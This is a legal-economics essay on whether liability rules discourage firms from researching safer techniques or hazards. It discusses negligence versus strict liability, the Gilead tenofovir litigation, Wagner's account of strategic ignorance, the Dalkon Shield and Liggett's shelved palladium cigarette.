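Courts could require less care from firms that adopt a safer technique. In the example from the last section, a court might require 0.4 units of care, instead of 0.92, from a company that adopts the cheaper technique. The company would spend $16 million a year, slightly less than before the discovery, and residual harm would fall from $80 million to $67 million. Society would give up about $6.4 million of the possible $21.2 million gain, but the company would no longer have a reason to avoid the technique.

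### Insolvency

Insolvency weakens strict liability because a company cannot pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to choose the safer release, although that release would reduce expected harm by $40 billion. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might help the developer persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, which would save it from bankruptcy.

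His second example has three safety regimes, a possible harm of $200 billion and a developer with $5 billion in assets. The table shows what each regime would cost the developer under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected payment | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
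| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger regimes. His figures support this only for the advanced regime, which costs $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic regime once expected liability is included. Moving from basic to comprehensive costs another $190 million and saves at most $50 million in expected payments. If courts demanded the comprehensive regime, a developer that cared only about these costs would choose to be negligent.

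Insolvency reduces the return on research in the same way. Suppose research could halve the cost of the comprehensive regime to $100 million. A strictly liable developer able to pay for all the harm would save $100 million. The developer with $5 billion would save nothing because the basic regime would still be its cheapest choice, even under a negligence rule that required the comprehensive regime. If courts raised the standard from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one, this developer would fall back to the basic regime, doubling the chance of a catastrophe.

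Jacob and Spaeter (2016), in *Large-Scale Risks and Technological Change*, find a milder effect when firms vary in wealth. Under strict liability, well-capitalised firms may adopt a safer but more expensive technology even if the law caps their liability at their net value. Fewer firms do so than under unlimited liability, though a suitable tax can increase the number. Endres and Friehe (2011), in *Energy Economics*, show that polluters who pay for less than the full harm they cause may instead overinvest in research on some kinds of pollution control. For example, a technique that makes only light control cheaper could be worth more to a firm that controls its pollution too little.

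### Results that hold across the models

The case for strict liability is most consistent when firms can pay in full, have no market power and do not copy one another. It extends to the choice between lines of research. Endres and Friehe (2013), in *Led on the Wrong Track?*, find that polluters choose the socially best kind of innovation under strict liability but may choose the wrong kind under negligence, so under negligence a large research budget can still go to the wrong projects. Endres and Friehe (2012), in *Generalized Progress of Abatement Technology*, allow for improvements in production as well as in pollution control, and find that this drastically changes incentives under negligence, while strict liability performs as well as before.

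In many models of negligence, research incentives depend on how and when policy makers set the standard. Many of the results that favour negligence assume that a well-informed policy maker sets the standard first, so they are hard to apply to courts that know less than a company that controls its own research.

The ranking of strict liability and negligence is much less stable. Copying can favour negligence, market power can make either rule produce too much or too little research, and insolvency removes much of strict liability's advantage where the possible harm is greatest.

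## Does the law require a firm to look for something safer?

A legal standard that covered research as well as precautions would remove a company's reason to avoid finding safer techniques. But American courts compare what a defendant did with the techniques available at the time, and rarely ask whether it should have looked for better ones.

### Techniques that already exist

This limit applies to *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugboat case in which Judge Hand held that custom is no defence. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge. Hand (1932) recounts that the trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no radio receivers to pick up a storm warning in time.

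Only one towing line supplied its tugs with receivers. The others relied on the crews' private sets, which did not work on these tugs. In the passage reproduced in Whitney's *Economics 319*, Hand observed that an adequate receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable. He wrote that a whole industry can lag in adopting "new and available devices", a phrase that later courts have quoted, according to Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*. The tug owners were negligent because they had not bought an available device, one already on sale. If nobody had yet made a reliable receiver, going without one would not have been a breach, and Hand's reasoning would not have obliged the owners to pay an engineer to develop one.

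Design-defect law has a similar limit. Many states, like Texas, require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. In California, by contrast, for most products the plaintiff must prove that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But Justice Groban explains in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) that the jury still weighs the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer alternative. A plaintiff who cannot point to a safer alternative therefore has a weaker case.

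Under the state-of-the-art defence, a maker can argue that nobody could have known of the danger, or of a way to avoid it, when it sold the product. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2024), makers there must warn of risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. An older Restatement also protects makers of useful products that nobody can make safe "in the present state of human knowledge". The duty to warn of knowable risks gives companies some reason to test their products for hazards, but it does not oblige them to invent a remedy.

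Under each of these rules, a discovery can change what a company must do, while a failure to discover usually changes nothing.

A new technique can also create duties towards people who use older products. In *Hernandez v. Badger Construction Equipment Co.* (1994), which the California Court of Appeal discusses, a jury found no design defect in a piece of heavy equipment but found the manufacturer negligent. An appeal court upheld the verdict. Once the manufacturer had made a safety device standard equipment, it could be liable for not taking reasonable steps to protect users of earlier machines. Posner had warned Ford of much the same problem in 1981. A manufacturer that had never developed the device would have avoided this particular claim.

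### Two HIV drugs

It is harder to say what a company must do with a safer technique that it has found but not finished developing. California's courts considered this question in the litigation against Gilead Sciences.

In 1991 Gilead obtained exclusive rights to tenofovir, a compound that acts against HIV. Tenofovir does not work when swallowed and harms the kidneys when injected, so the company needed a modified form that patients could take by mouth. It created two, tenofovir disoproxil fumarate (TDF) and tenofovir alafenamide fumarate (TAF). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved TDF in October 2001. TDF suppressed HIV but could damage patients' kidneys and bones.

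A month later, Gilead applied to test TAF in people. It ran a 14-day trial in which 20 people took TAF and 10 took TDF. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, saying the two drugs did not appear different enough. It resumed work in 2010, began its first large trial in 2013 and won approval in November 2015, two years before its TDF patent expired.

About 24,000 patients sued Gilead. They alleged that the company knew by 2004 that TAF was as effective as TDF and less toxic, but shelved TAF because it would have taken sales from TDF. They said Gilead could profit from both drugs in turn by waiting to release TAF until the TDF patent was about to expire, and that TAF could have reached patients as early as 2006.

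Gilead's *Court of Appeal Supplemental Response Brief* contends that the company stopped developing TAF before it could know the drug was safer, and that it did so because of patients' needs, not money. Gilead later argued that if TAF had proved clearly better, it would have earned the company an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013. That estimate ends four years before the TDF patent expired, so it leaves out the later sales that the patients accused Gilead of protecting. According to the patients' evidence, TAF-based drugs brought in $53.7 billion from 2015 to 2021.

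No court decided whose account was right. The California Court of Appeal noted in its *Order Modifying Opinion and Denying Rehearing* (2024) that Gilead had not sought summary judgment on the ground that it lacked knowledge of TAF's advantages. Even if accurate, the patients' account describes a company protecting an older product's sales, not one trying to avoid a higher standard of care, so it is weak evidence that liability was the motive. The case matters more for what the judges said about the incentives a legal duty would create.

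The patients did not argue that Gilead should have withdrawn TDF. They also did not try to prove that it was defective, because they feared that federal drug law would override any claim that required proof of a defect in an FDA-approved drug. They told the California Court of Appeal that they were not admitting TDF was free of defects. The California Supreme Court nevertheless treated TDF as "concededly nondefective", and much of its reasoning depends on that premise.

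### The 2024 appeal ruling

In January 2024 the California Court of Appeal allowed the negligence claim to proceed. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and the court held that this duty can require more of a manufacturer than selling products without defects. Its main precedent was *Mexicali Rose v. Superior Court* (1992), which held that a restaurant could be negligent for leaving a bone in a chicken enchilada even though the bone did not make the food defective.

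A closer precedent is the Idaho case *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), in which a federal appeals court upheld a negligence verdict against a vaccine maker even though the jury had cleared the company of strict liability. The court reasoned that the jury could have found that the vaccine was not defective but that the company was negligent for failing to develop a safer one it knew about.

Gilead described the patients' claim as a "duty to innovate". The appeal court rejected this because the patients accepted that no company has to invent a safer drug. The judges agreed that an endless obligation to improve products would be "unworkable and unwarranted". They ruled that a duty of reasonable care arose only when a company had already invented an alternative that it knew was safer than its existing drug and at least as effective.

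As a fallback, Gilead proposed that no duty should arise until the alternative had passed Phase III trials, the large human studies that normally precede FDA approval. The patients replied that this would make the duty largely ineffective, because a company could avoid it by shelving a drug before Phase III. The court left the question open because the record had no evidence on how often Phase III trials overturn promising earlier results.

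The same judges dismissed a claim that Gilead had fraudulently concealed what it knew about TAF. The patients had cited evidence that some Gilead employees worried that this information would change doctors' view of TDF's risks. The judges reasoned that patients could not yet take TAF, so information about it would not have helped anyone choose a treatment. On this reasoning, a company need not tell users of its existing drug that it is developing a safer one.

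### The Supreme Court's decision

The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case in May 2024 and heard argument in May 2026, according to GMSR's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. Others filed dozens of briefs supporting Gilead, and Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don't have 'duty to innovate', California court rules* lists Uber and Lyft among the companies that urged a reversal. On 3 August 2026 the court ruled six to one for Gilead and ordered summary judgment on every claim.

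Justice Groban, writing for five of the seven justices, doubted that a manufacturer could be negligent towards users of a product that has no defect, but he did not decide the point. He assumed that a duty to those users might exist and used the factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) to ask whether to make an exception to it. Those factors include how foreseeable the harm was and how a duty would affect the community.

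Groban's reasoning about foreseeability relied on the high failure rate of new drugs. The FDA estimates that only about a third of drugs in Phase II trials advance to Phase III, and 25 to 30 percent of those in Phase III advance further. Groban concluded that a company cannot reliably know before Phase III that a new drug is safer than an existing one. Even a successful drug would help a particular patient only if the FDA approved it and the patient's doctor prescribed it.

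Groban cited Gilead's estimate that finishing TAF would cost about $100 million, and a government figure that 9.6 percent of drugs entering Phase I trials win approval. Those odds make the benefit of continuing uncertain, but they do not show that stopping was reasonable. Under the Hand formula, a one-in-ten chance of success would justify spending $100 million if success would prevent more than $1 billion of harm. That is about $42,000 for each of the 24,000 plaintiffs, if TAF would have spared all of them. TAF's odds were probably better than average because it was another form of a compound that already worked. But it would not have spared every plaintiff, and Gilead may have had better uses for the money.

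The majority argued that the duty could distort research incentives. Groban feared that companies would neglect diseases with no treatment, because the duty would apply only to alternatives to drugs they already sold. He also thought they might decline to run early studies of backup drugs, since a promising result could later become evidence against them. Or they might delay a useful drug until they had tested every backup. Car makers could face the same problem with technology such as automatic emergency braking. He wrote that manufacturers might avoid researching safety improvements "altogether" for fear of how plaintiffs would use the preliminary findings.

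This is close to the argument that negligence discourages safety research, but Groban used it to justify less liability, while many of the economic models support strict liability. He also relied on *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), in which the same court had refused to impose strict liability for the design of prescription drugs, partly because it might discourage research. Most of the models are about how safely a company carries out an activity it has already chosen, whereas the court in *Brown* feared that companies would not develop or sell some beneficial drugs at all.

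Chief Justice Guerrero agreed only with the result. She thought California precedent already required proof of a defect, so the court did not need to discuss exceptions. The law already requires a manufacturer to adopt a safer design when the danger justifies the burden. By not alleging a defect, she reasoned, the patients had given up the argument that TDF's side effects justified the cost of bringing TAF to market. She criticised the majority for leaving manufacturers in other industries uncertain about their duties.

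Justice Kruger, joined by two others in the majority, stressed that the court had assumed a broader duty only for the sake of argument. She thought precedent ruled out the patients' theory. Including Guerrero, four of the seven justices took this view, although one of the four was an appeal court judge sitting temporarily.

In dissent, Justice Evans accused the majority of granting drug makers "sweeping immunity". She would have let a jury decide what Gilead knew, since juries already judge equally complicated evidence in asbestos and design-defect cases. She argued that Gilead faced little of the usual commercial pressure to sell a safer product, because patients who needed a tenofovir drug could get one only from Gilead. By her account, Gilead had more than $700 million in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2003 and estimated in internal documents that the remaining cost of approval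 was $82 million. A company that put its money into a more urgent medical need would almost certainly defeat a negligence claim.

Groban replied that neither Evans nor the patients had found any decision recognising a duty to develop an alternative to a product that the plaintiffs conceded was not defective. *Toner* comes close, but the finding that the vaccine was not defective came from a jury rather than a concession.

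### Testing the predictions about research

The majority predicted both that companies would put too much effort into alternatives to their existing drugs and that they would avoid studying such alternatives. Both predictions can be true if companies start fewer of these studies but finish more of the ones they start. A duty that begins when a company has promising results would have roughly this effect, because it makes stopping more expensive without penalising a company that never began.

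The number of studies companies would abandon depends on why they run them. Groban noted that drug makers commonly develop backups because any one candidate is likely to fail. Suppose an early study of a backup costs $5 million, and the main drug has a 40 percent chance of failing, which would make the backup worth $100 million. The study is then worth $35 million on average after its cost. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that the main drug will succeed and the backup will look safer, so that the duty applies. The company would cancel the study only if the duty would cost it more than $175 million in that event.

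A study that begins after the main drug has won approval is worth much less as insurance against that drug's failure, so a duty would discourage it more easily. Gilead's human trial of TAF was one such study. The majority's fear is therefore more plausible for improvements to successful drugs than for the routine development of backups.

The majority had little evidence on how companies would respond. As Evans pointed out, it relied largely on arguments from Gilead and its supporters. In *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp.* (2017), the same court had dismissed a similar warning about innovation because the company gave no sufficient basis for it. Evans also cited a 2013 RAND study that found drug litigation had substantial social benefits and costs but could not determine which were larger.

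Her own prediction has a similar weakness. She observed that research had continued, including work on backup drugs, even though drug makers had in theory always owed a duty of ordinary care. But companies are unlikely to have changed their research plans because of a claim that almost nobody had brought. She also expected the duty to speed up safer drugs without discouraging their development. That is plausible for a drug whose advantages the company already knows, but a company deciding whether to run the first study could still avoid the duty by not running it.

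Without a duty to launch a safer drug, a company takes less risk by running an early study, because it can still launch or shelve the new drug if it looks safer. This supports the majority's view that its rule protects early research, but patients benefit from that research only if the company finishes and sells the drug. When a safer drug would mainly take sales from a patented one, the rule gives the company no reason to bring it to market quickly.

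The ruling also leaves some legal risk in early research. Groban noted that injured patients could still try to show that an existing drug was negligently designed because a better alternative was available. The company's own early studies might help them. If federal law blocks most such claims against approved drugs, as the patients contended, the risk is small for drug makers but remains for manufacturers of other products.

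### What the ruling leaves open

The court held broadly that drug manufacturers owe users of a nondefective drug no duty of care when deciding "whether and when to commercialize" an allegedly safer alternative. Groban's reasoning is narrower. He justified the exception for alternatives that had not yet been through large-scale human testing or won FDA approval, and almost everything he wrote about foreseeability depends on that condition. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) also reads the ruling narrowly, but Evans thought the ruling appeared to protect companies even after Phase III. A case about a drug that passed its Phase III trials before the company shelved it would show which reading is right.

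The court also declined to decide whether manufacturers outside the drug industry have such a duty. The majority's argument about knowledge would be weaker for a car maker, which can know that a new brake works better without completing clinical trials. It might also be weaker in a negligence claim against an AI developer. But the four justices who thought precedent required a defect would probably reject a claim about any safe, nondefective product.

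Other states may differ. The California Court of Appeal noted that federal judges had read Wisconsin law to require a defect, whereas Idaho law in *Toner* did not. In 2023, a federal judge in a case against Gilead on the same facts rejected the company's argument that it could not be negligent if it was not strictly liable. Legislatures could also act, as Evans urged California's to consider. The advocacy group PrEP4All criticised the outcome in *California Supreme Court Decision Leaves Thousands of People Living with HIV* (2026), describing patients left without accountability for decisions that put profit ahead of their safety.

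None of these judges would have required Gilead to look for a safer drug. Evans approvingly quoted the appeal court's rejection of an endless obligation to improve products. The judges disagreed about what a company must do once its research has begun to succeed. If a duty arises only when a company knows an alternative is safer, and it can know this only after Phase III, the company can avoid the duty by stopping after Phase II.

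## Can a firm reduce its liability by not learning about risks?

A company can avoid a duty of care even before it has a safer alternative, by never finding out that its existing product is dangerous. This is often called strategic ignorance. The incentive to do hazard research differs from the incentive to do precaution research because a new safety technique mainly changes what a company must spend from now on, while a newly discovered hazard can also make it liable for harm it has already done, perhaps to people who do not yet know what made them ill.

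### What a damaging finding does in court

A plaintiff who blames a chemical for her cancer has to prove both general causation (whether exposure can cause the injury in anyone) and specific causation (whether it caused her injury), a distinction Sanders, Faigman and colleagues draw in *Differential Etiology*. Proof of general causation comes from studies of groups, such as animal experiments and surveys of exposed workers. If the company's own study is the only one, it gives the plaintiff the evidence she could least afford to produce herself.

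The study also helps show that the harm was foreseeable. A company without data can argue that nobody knew of the danger, but once it has a worrying report, it has to justify every sale it makes afterward. The report is also evidence that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan adds that evidence of culpability makes juries more likely to award large sums for pain and suffering.

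### Why makers of toxic products may prefer not to test

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that requiring plaintiffs to prove causation in practice shields manufacturers from liability when they remain ignorant of their products' risks. She separates questions that science cannot answer, often because nobody may deliberately expose people to a suspected carcinogen, from "preventable" uncertainties that ordinary tests would resolve. Courts make the plaintiff resolve both kinds, even though the manufacturer knows what is in the product, which is often a legally protected trade secret, and receives the complaints about it. Government laboratories do little of the missing testing. By 1987 they had tested only 308 substances for cancer in animals, and each study took six to eight years. A manufacturer that does no tests can therefore expect that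 nobody else will do them soon.

A long delay between exposure and disease strengthens a company's incentive not to test. At 7 percent interest, damages of $100 million due in 20 years are equivalent to only about $26 million today, and the managers who decided against testing may have left by then.

Margaret Berger, another law professor, made a similar argument in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). According to Pierce's *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, she argued that plaintiffs can rarely prove causation, and that requiring them to prove it encourages companies to test too little and to keep quiet about what they know.

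Wagner limits her claim to harms that are slow to appear and hard to trace. If a product injures people immediately, or causes a disease so rare that doctors can link it to one substance, plaintiffs can often prove causation without the company's research.

Her main evidence is a 1984 study by the US National Research Council. It found no toxicity information for about 80 percent of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals in commerce. The figure was 38 percent for pesticides and their ingredients and 25 percent for drugs and their ingredients, both of which generally had to be tested before sale. Pierce puts the cheapest useful screening test at less than $10,000, so cost alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. But liability may not explain it either, because customers seldom reward a manufacturer for testing and rivals can use published results for free. The figures are better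 evidence that companies test when regulators require it than that liability discourages testing. They are also old, and in 2016 Congress made it easier for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to order tests.

Wagner also found, across 43 chemicals, a correlation of 0.94 between the number of epidemiological studies (studies of disease patterns in human populations) of a chemical and the number of published court opinions about injuries from it. She takes this as a sign that research invites lawsuits, but lawsuits can also prompt research, as she reports happened with the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. Long-term laboratory studies, the kind a manufacturer could most easily run before selling a product, showed no such correlation. And about 95 percent of the epidemiological studies whose authors Wagner could trace came from universities and research institutions, so the correlation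 is little evidence of what happens to companies that do their own research.

Bendectin also shows that makers of safe products may have reason to avoid research. After a 1979 study suggested a link to birth defects, lawsuits multiplied. The drug left the market in 1983, and scientists came to agree that it was at most a weak cause of birth defects. The first study of a product can be inconclusive or wrong, and the company may face years of litigation before better studies resolve the question.

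### The Dalkon Shield

A.H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive device, in the United States from 1971 to 1974. Its tail string was made of many fine filaments that could draw bacteria into the womb, and many users suffered pelvic infections.

Wagner quotes internal memos published by the journalist Morton Mintz. Robins's director of scientific development wrote that the company had inadequate animal data on the device's long-term safety. Another director warned that the string had not had any formal stability testing. The project coordinator wrote that Robins had been selling the device for almost three years and that it was "about time" to collect data on how conditions in the womb affected it. In *Hilliard v. A.H. Robins Co.* (1983), the California Court of Appeal found substantial evidence that the company had consciously decided not to test the device before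 or during marketing.

The memos show that senior staff knew the tests were missing, but not that fear of liability was the reason. Robins also apparently failed to disclose that the device contained copper, to keep the FDA from regulating it as a drug. Testing could have threatened sales as well as created evidence for lawsuits.

Whatever its motive, Robins did not escape liability by not testing the device. Outside researchers linked the device to infections, thousands of women sued, and Robins filed for bankruptcy in 1985. These women could trace their injuries to a particular device far more easily than a cancer patient can trace a tumour to a solvent she handled decades earlier. The decision not to test also became evidence against Robins, since it could look like the reckless indifference for which courts award punitive damages.

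### When liability rewards testing

Whether a company gains from studying a hazard depends on what courts hold it responsible for knowing. Steven Shavell analysed this in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). A simple example illustrates his results, as Goeschl and Pfrommer report them.

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a company's product is dangerous. If it is, it will cause $400 million of harm, which a $160 million safeguard would reduce to $80 million. Without a test, the expected harm is $100 million, and the safeguard is not worth buying because it would prevent only $80 million of harm on average. A test would show whether the product is dangerous, so the company could buy the safeguard only if it was needed. The expected total cost to society would fall to $60 million, which is a quarter of the $240 million combined cost of the safeguard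 and the remaining harm, so the test is worth $40 million.

The table shows the company's expected costs in millions of dollars, excluding the cost of the test and assuming that victims can always prove causation.

| Rule | Without the test | With the test | Company's gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Negligence, judged by what the company knew | 0 | 40 | −40 |
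| Negligence, judged by how dangerous the product really was | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Under strict liability, the company gains exactly as much from testing as society does. Under negligence, if courts consider only what the company knew, a company that hasn't tested its product has no duty to buy the safeguard, so it would refuse even a free test. If courts instead judge the company by the true danger, it gains more from testing than society does, because once it learns of the danger and buys the safeguard, it no longer pays for the remaining harm. It would pay $50 million for a test worth only $40 million to society.

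Shavell found two negligence rules that avoid both errors. The first sets the standard of care at the level appropriate for a company that had done all the worthwhile research. In the example, courts would expect the company to test and to act on the result only if the test cost less than $40 million. The second holds the company liable if either its research or its care was inadequate.

The incentive to learn can also be too strong in other settings. Louis Kaplow and Shavell (1992) studied people who can take legal advice to learn how much harm their actions will cause. According to Goeschl and Pfrommer, Kaplow and Shavell found that strict liability gives people the right incentive to seek this advice, while negligence leads them to seek too much.

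Omri Ben-Shahar (1998) asked whether courts should judge a new product with hindsight or by the knowledge available when the company sold it. Goeschl and Pfrommer report that both approaches can lead to too much or too little care, except that judging by what was known at the time of sale gives companies the right incentive to invest in safety devices before they start selling.

In all of these models, someone can learn about the risk privately before any harm occurs. Goeschl and Pfrommer instead consider risks that only widespread use reveals, such as the spread of genes from modified crops to neighbouring farms. Everyone learns from the first users' experience, but under strict liability those users pay for all the harm, so they may not start. A specially designed negligence standard can persuade the users who benefit most to start, which produces knowledge that strict liability would have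 prevented.

### The causation argument against strict liability

Wagner objects that Shavell's case for strict liability assumes plaintiffs can get the evidence they need from other sources. If only a study by the company could prove causation, the company may pay very little in damages for an untested product, whether the rule is strict liability or negligence.

Suppose that victims have only a 10 percent chance of proving causation without the company's test, and that the test would give them the proof they need. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $10 million if it does not test and $60 million if it does, so not testing saves it $50 million. Under a negligence rule that holds the company responsible for what it should have known, it expects to pay $10 million if it does not test and $40 million if it does, so not testing saves it $30 million. The saving is larger under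 strict liability because the company pays for the expected residual harm of $20 million only under that rule.

Ramakrishnan's causation argument against strict liability is that it increases the cost to a company of evidence that its products can cause harm. In the example, a free test is worthwhile for the company under strict liability only if victims would otherwise have at least a 60 percent chance of proving causation. Under the negligence rule, the threshold is 40 percent. But many courts may consider only what the company knew, and then not testing saves it $40 million whatever the victims' chance of proving causation. Strict liability discourages testing less than that rule does once the victims' chance exceeds 20 percent.

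Its defenders can also reply that strict liability removes the penalty for having known about a danger. The company pays for the harm whether or not it was careful, so a memo showing that it knew of the danger doesn't increase ordinary damages. Ramakrishnan considers this at most a partial solution, because awareness still affects punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish these awards, but he thinks that would have a serious drawback, since compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

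He also argues that negligence liability discourages companies from hiding that they caused harm. His example is an AI developer that could let anyone download its model, which would make misuse harder to trace than offering access through a service that keeps records. A jury might find the riskier, downloadable release careless under negligence, but carelessness is irrelevant under strict liability.

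This threat is weak if victims of negligence must still fully prove causation, but courts sometimes relax that requirement when a defendant was clearly negligent. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool with no lifeguard and no witnesses. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths. If courts treated a failure to test the same way, they could raise the victims' chance of success above the 40 percent at which testing pays. A court could also shift the burden under strict liability, but if it did so because the company failed to test, it would have to decide whether the company should have tested, which is a question about negligence.

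### Duties to test and report

Manufacturers have a duty under American law to test their products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must "test and inspect his product" and keep up with scientific knowledge. The amount of testing should match the possible danger. A company can breach this duty by not testing, testing too small a sample or ignoring how customers actually use the product. But a plaintiff who proves a breach must still prove that the product caused her injury, and she may be unable to because the company never tested it.

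Liability for what a company should have known has the same weakness. It discourages ignorance when a test would have revealed the danger and plaintiffs can prove causation without that test, as many Dalkon Shield users could. It discourages ignorance much less when nobody outside the company is studying its chemical.

A company that tests can cite its testing as evidence of reasonable care. Some states give a complete defence to companies whose research met the state of the art. Others do not recognise this defence, and plaintiffs often choose where to sue. A company whose research falls slightly short of the standard may lose the defence and still have its own adverse results used against it in court. The defence is therefore most useful to companies that can afford thorough testing and expect good results.

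Federal law requires chemical manufacturers to tell the EPA about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product poses a substantial risk. This makes it harder to conceal a finding, but it also gives manufacturers a reason not to look for risks, since the agency may respond to a report by demanding more tests or restricting sales. According to Wagner, only about 17 percent of the notices that companies filed for new chemicals contained any safety information on long-term effects. Reporting duties therefore work best when combined with compulsory testing.

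Berger and Wagner would strengthen the duty to test by letting plaintiffs enforce it without proving causation. Under Berger's proposal, a plaintiff could recover by proving exposure, an injury of a kind the substance might cause, and a negligent failure to test or warn. The company could avoid liability only by proving that its product was not the cause. Wagner would presume causation if the company had not done minimal testing, perhaps one or two short laboratory studies, and would give immunity to companies whose comprehensive tests found little risk. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner proposed that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate widespread harms they may be causing.

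Pierce accepts that current law discourages testing and that the damage could be substantial. But he expects courts to be no better at judging whether testing was adequate than at judging causation. The possible standards range from the $10,000 screening test to the research needed for a new drug, which he estimates costs $231 million. He imagines a cancer patient suing the sellers of his coffee and orange juice, both of which contain substances that cause cancer in animals. His objection is stronger against Berger's proposal, which has courts decide case by case whether testing was adequate, than against Wagner's, which would ideally have a panel of scientists define the minimum in advance.

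### Protecting what companies learn

Some laws also make it less legally risky for a company to learn about hazards. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. One reason for the rule is to avoid discouraging such improvements.

Rule 407's protection has large gaps. Plaintiffs can use the improvement for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. The rule does not cover a change that the company made before the plaintiff's injury, even if the product that injured her was an older model. Federal courts have also often admitted the internal investigation that led to an improvement, reasoning that the rule covers only the improvement. The rule therefore gives more protection to a company that fixes a problem than to one that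 only studies it. It also does not stop courts from expecting the new precaution in cases about later accidents.

Some judges doubt that such protection matters. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version of the rule to strict liability claims. It thought a mass producer was unlikely to forgo improvements, and risk many more lawsuits, just because a plaintiff might use them as evidence. The same court relied on nearly the opposite prediction in the Gilead case 52 years later.

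A privilege for internal safety reviews would protect the research directly. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal trial court protected the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death from disclosure, so that doctors could discuss their mistakes frankly. Courts have been reluctant to extend this idea. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies already do such reviews to avoid lawsuits. That reasoning is plausible for shipboard accidents, which people notice at once, but less so for the slow, untraceable diseases that concern Wagner. In 2005, Congress created a narrower privilege for safety analyses that hospitals and other health providers share with specialised organisations, though it does not cover patients' ordinary medical records.

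Companies can also have lawyers direct a safety review. Attorney–client privilege then protects what employees tell the lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A company that wants to keep the privilege has a reason not to share the results with anyone who could use them.

Full confidentiality would also weaken a company's incentive to fix the dangers it finds. Suppose the company in the earlier example tests its product under a complete privilege, learns that it is dangerous, and knows that victims still have only a 10 percent chance of proving causation. Under strict liability, the $160 million safeguard would reduce its expected damages by only $32 million, so it would save money by continuing to sell the product unchanged. Limiting the privilege to companies that fix what they find would avoid this, but a judge might have to read the confidential review to determine whether the company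 had fixed the danger.

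## Have firms suppressed safer techniques?

A company that shelves a finished safety technique and keeps others from using it behaves as the liability argument predicts. But the company may have shelved the technique because it cost too much, threatened sales of an existing product or did not work. Company documents and sworn testimony sometimes help show which reason applied.

A company that fears liability may worry that courts will require the technique from then on, which is the rising-standard effect. It may also worry that people hurt by its older products will use the technique to show that those products were defective, as Posner warned Ford in 1981.

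### Liggett's palladium cigarette

Researchers at the tobacco company Liggett worked for more than 20 years on a cigarette meant to cause less cancer. According to SourceWatch's *James D. Mold*, a wiki page about the company's assistant research director, they developed a catalyst of palladium and magnesium nitrate that purportedly destroyed cancer-causing compounds in the smoke. SourceWatch's *Palladium cigarette* reports that the catalyst made tobacco by-products burn more completely and that the smoke caused fewer tumours in animal tests. By 1978 Liggett had stocked large amounts of palladium to start production, but it abandoned the cigarette, known internally as XA, in about 1979. Mold said the company also forbade him to publish his research.

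Mold, who headed the project, later testified about the reasons in a lawsuit over a smoker's death. He said the company's managers felt that selling XA "would seriously indict them for having sold other types of cigarettes", but acknowledged that he was not among the managers who made the decision. SourceWatch also quotes him as saying that after 1975 lawyers attended every meeting on the project, collected the notes afterwards and had all documents sent to the legal department to keep them privileged. He said the legal department used every problem that came up to try to kill the project.

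The Seattle Times' *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research* reports that Lawrence Meyer, a former outside lawyer for Liggett, testified about XA for the state of Washington. His own lawyer had filed a summary of his recollections, which is described in *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*, a news story reposted by the Media Awareness Project. According to the summary, two groups pressured Joseph Greer, the general counsel of Liggett's tobacco division. Lawyers defending Liggett against smokers thought XA would undermine their case, and other tobacco companies feared "infinite liability" because selling a safe cigarette would amount to admitting that all the others were unsafe. Greer had died in 1985, so he could not confirm or deny this account.

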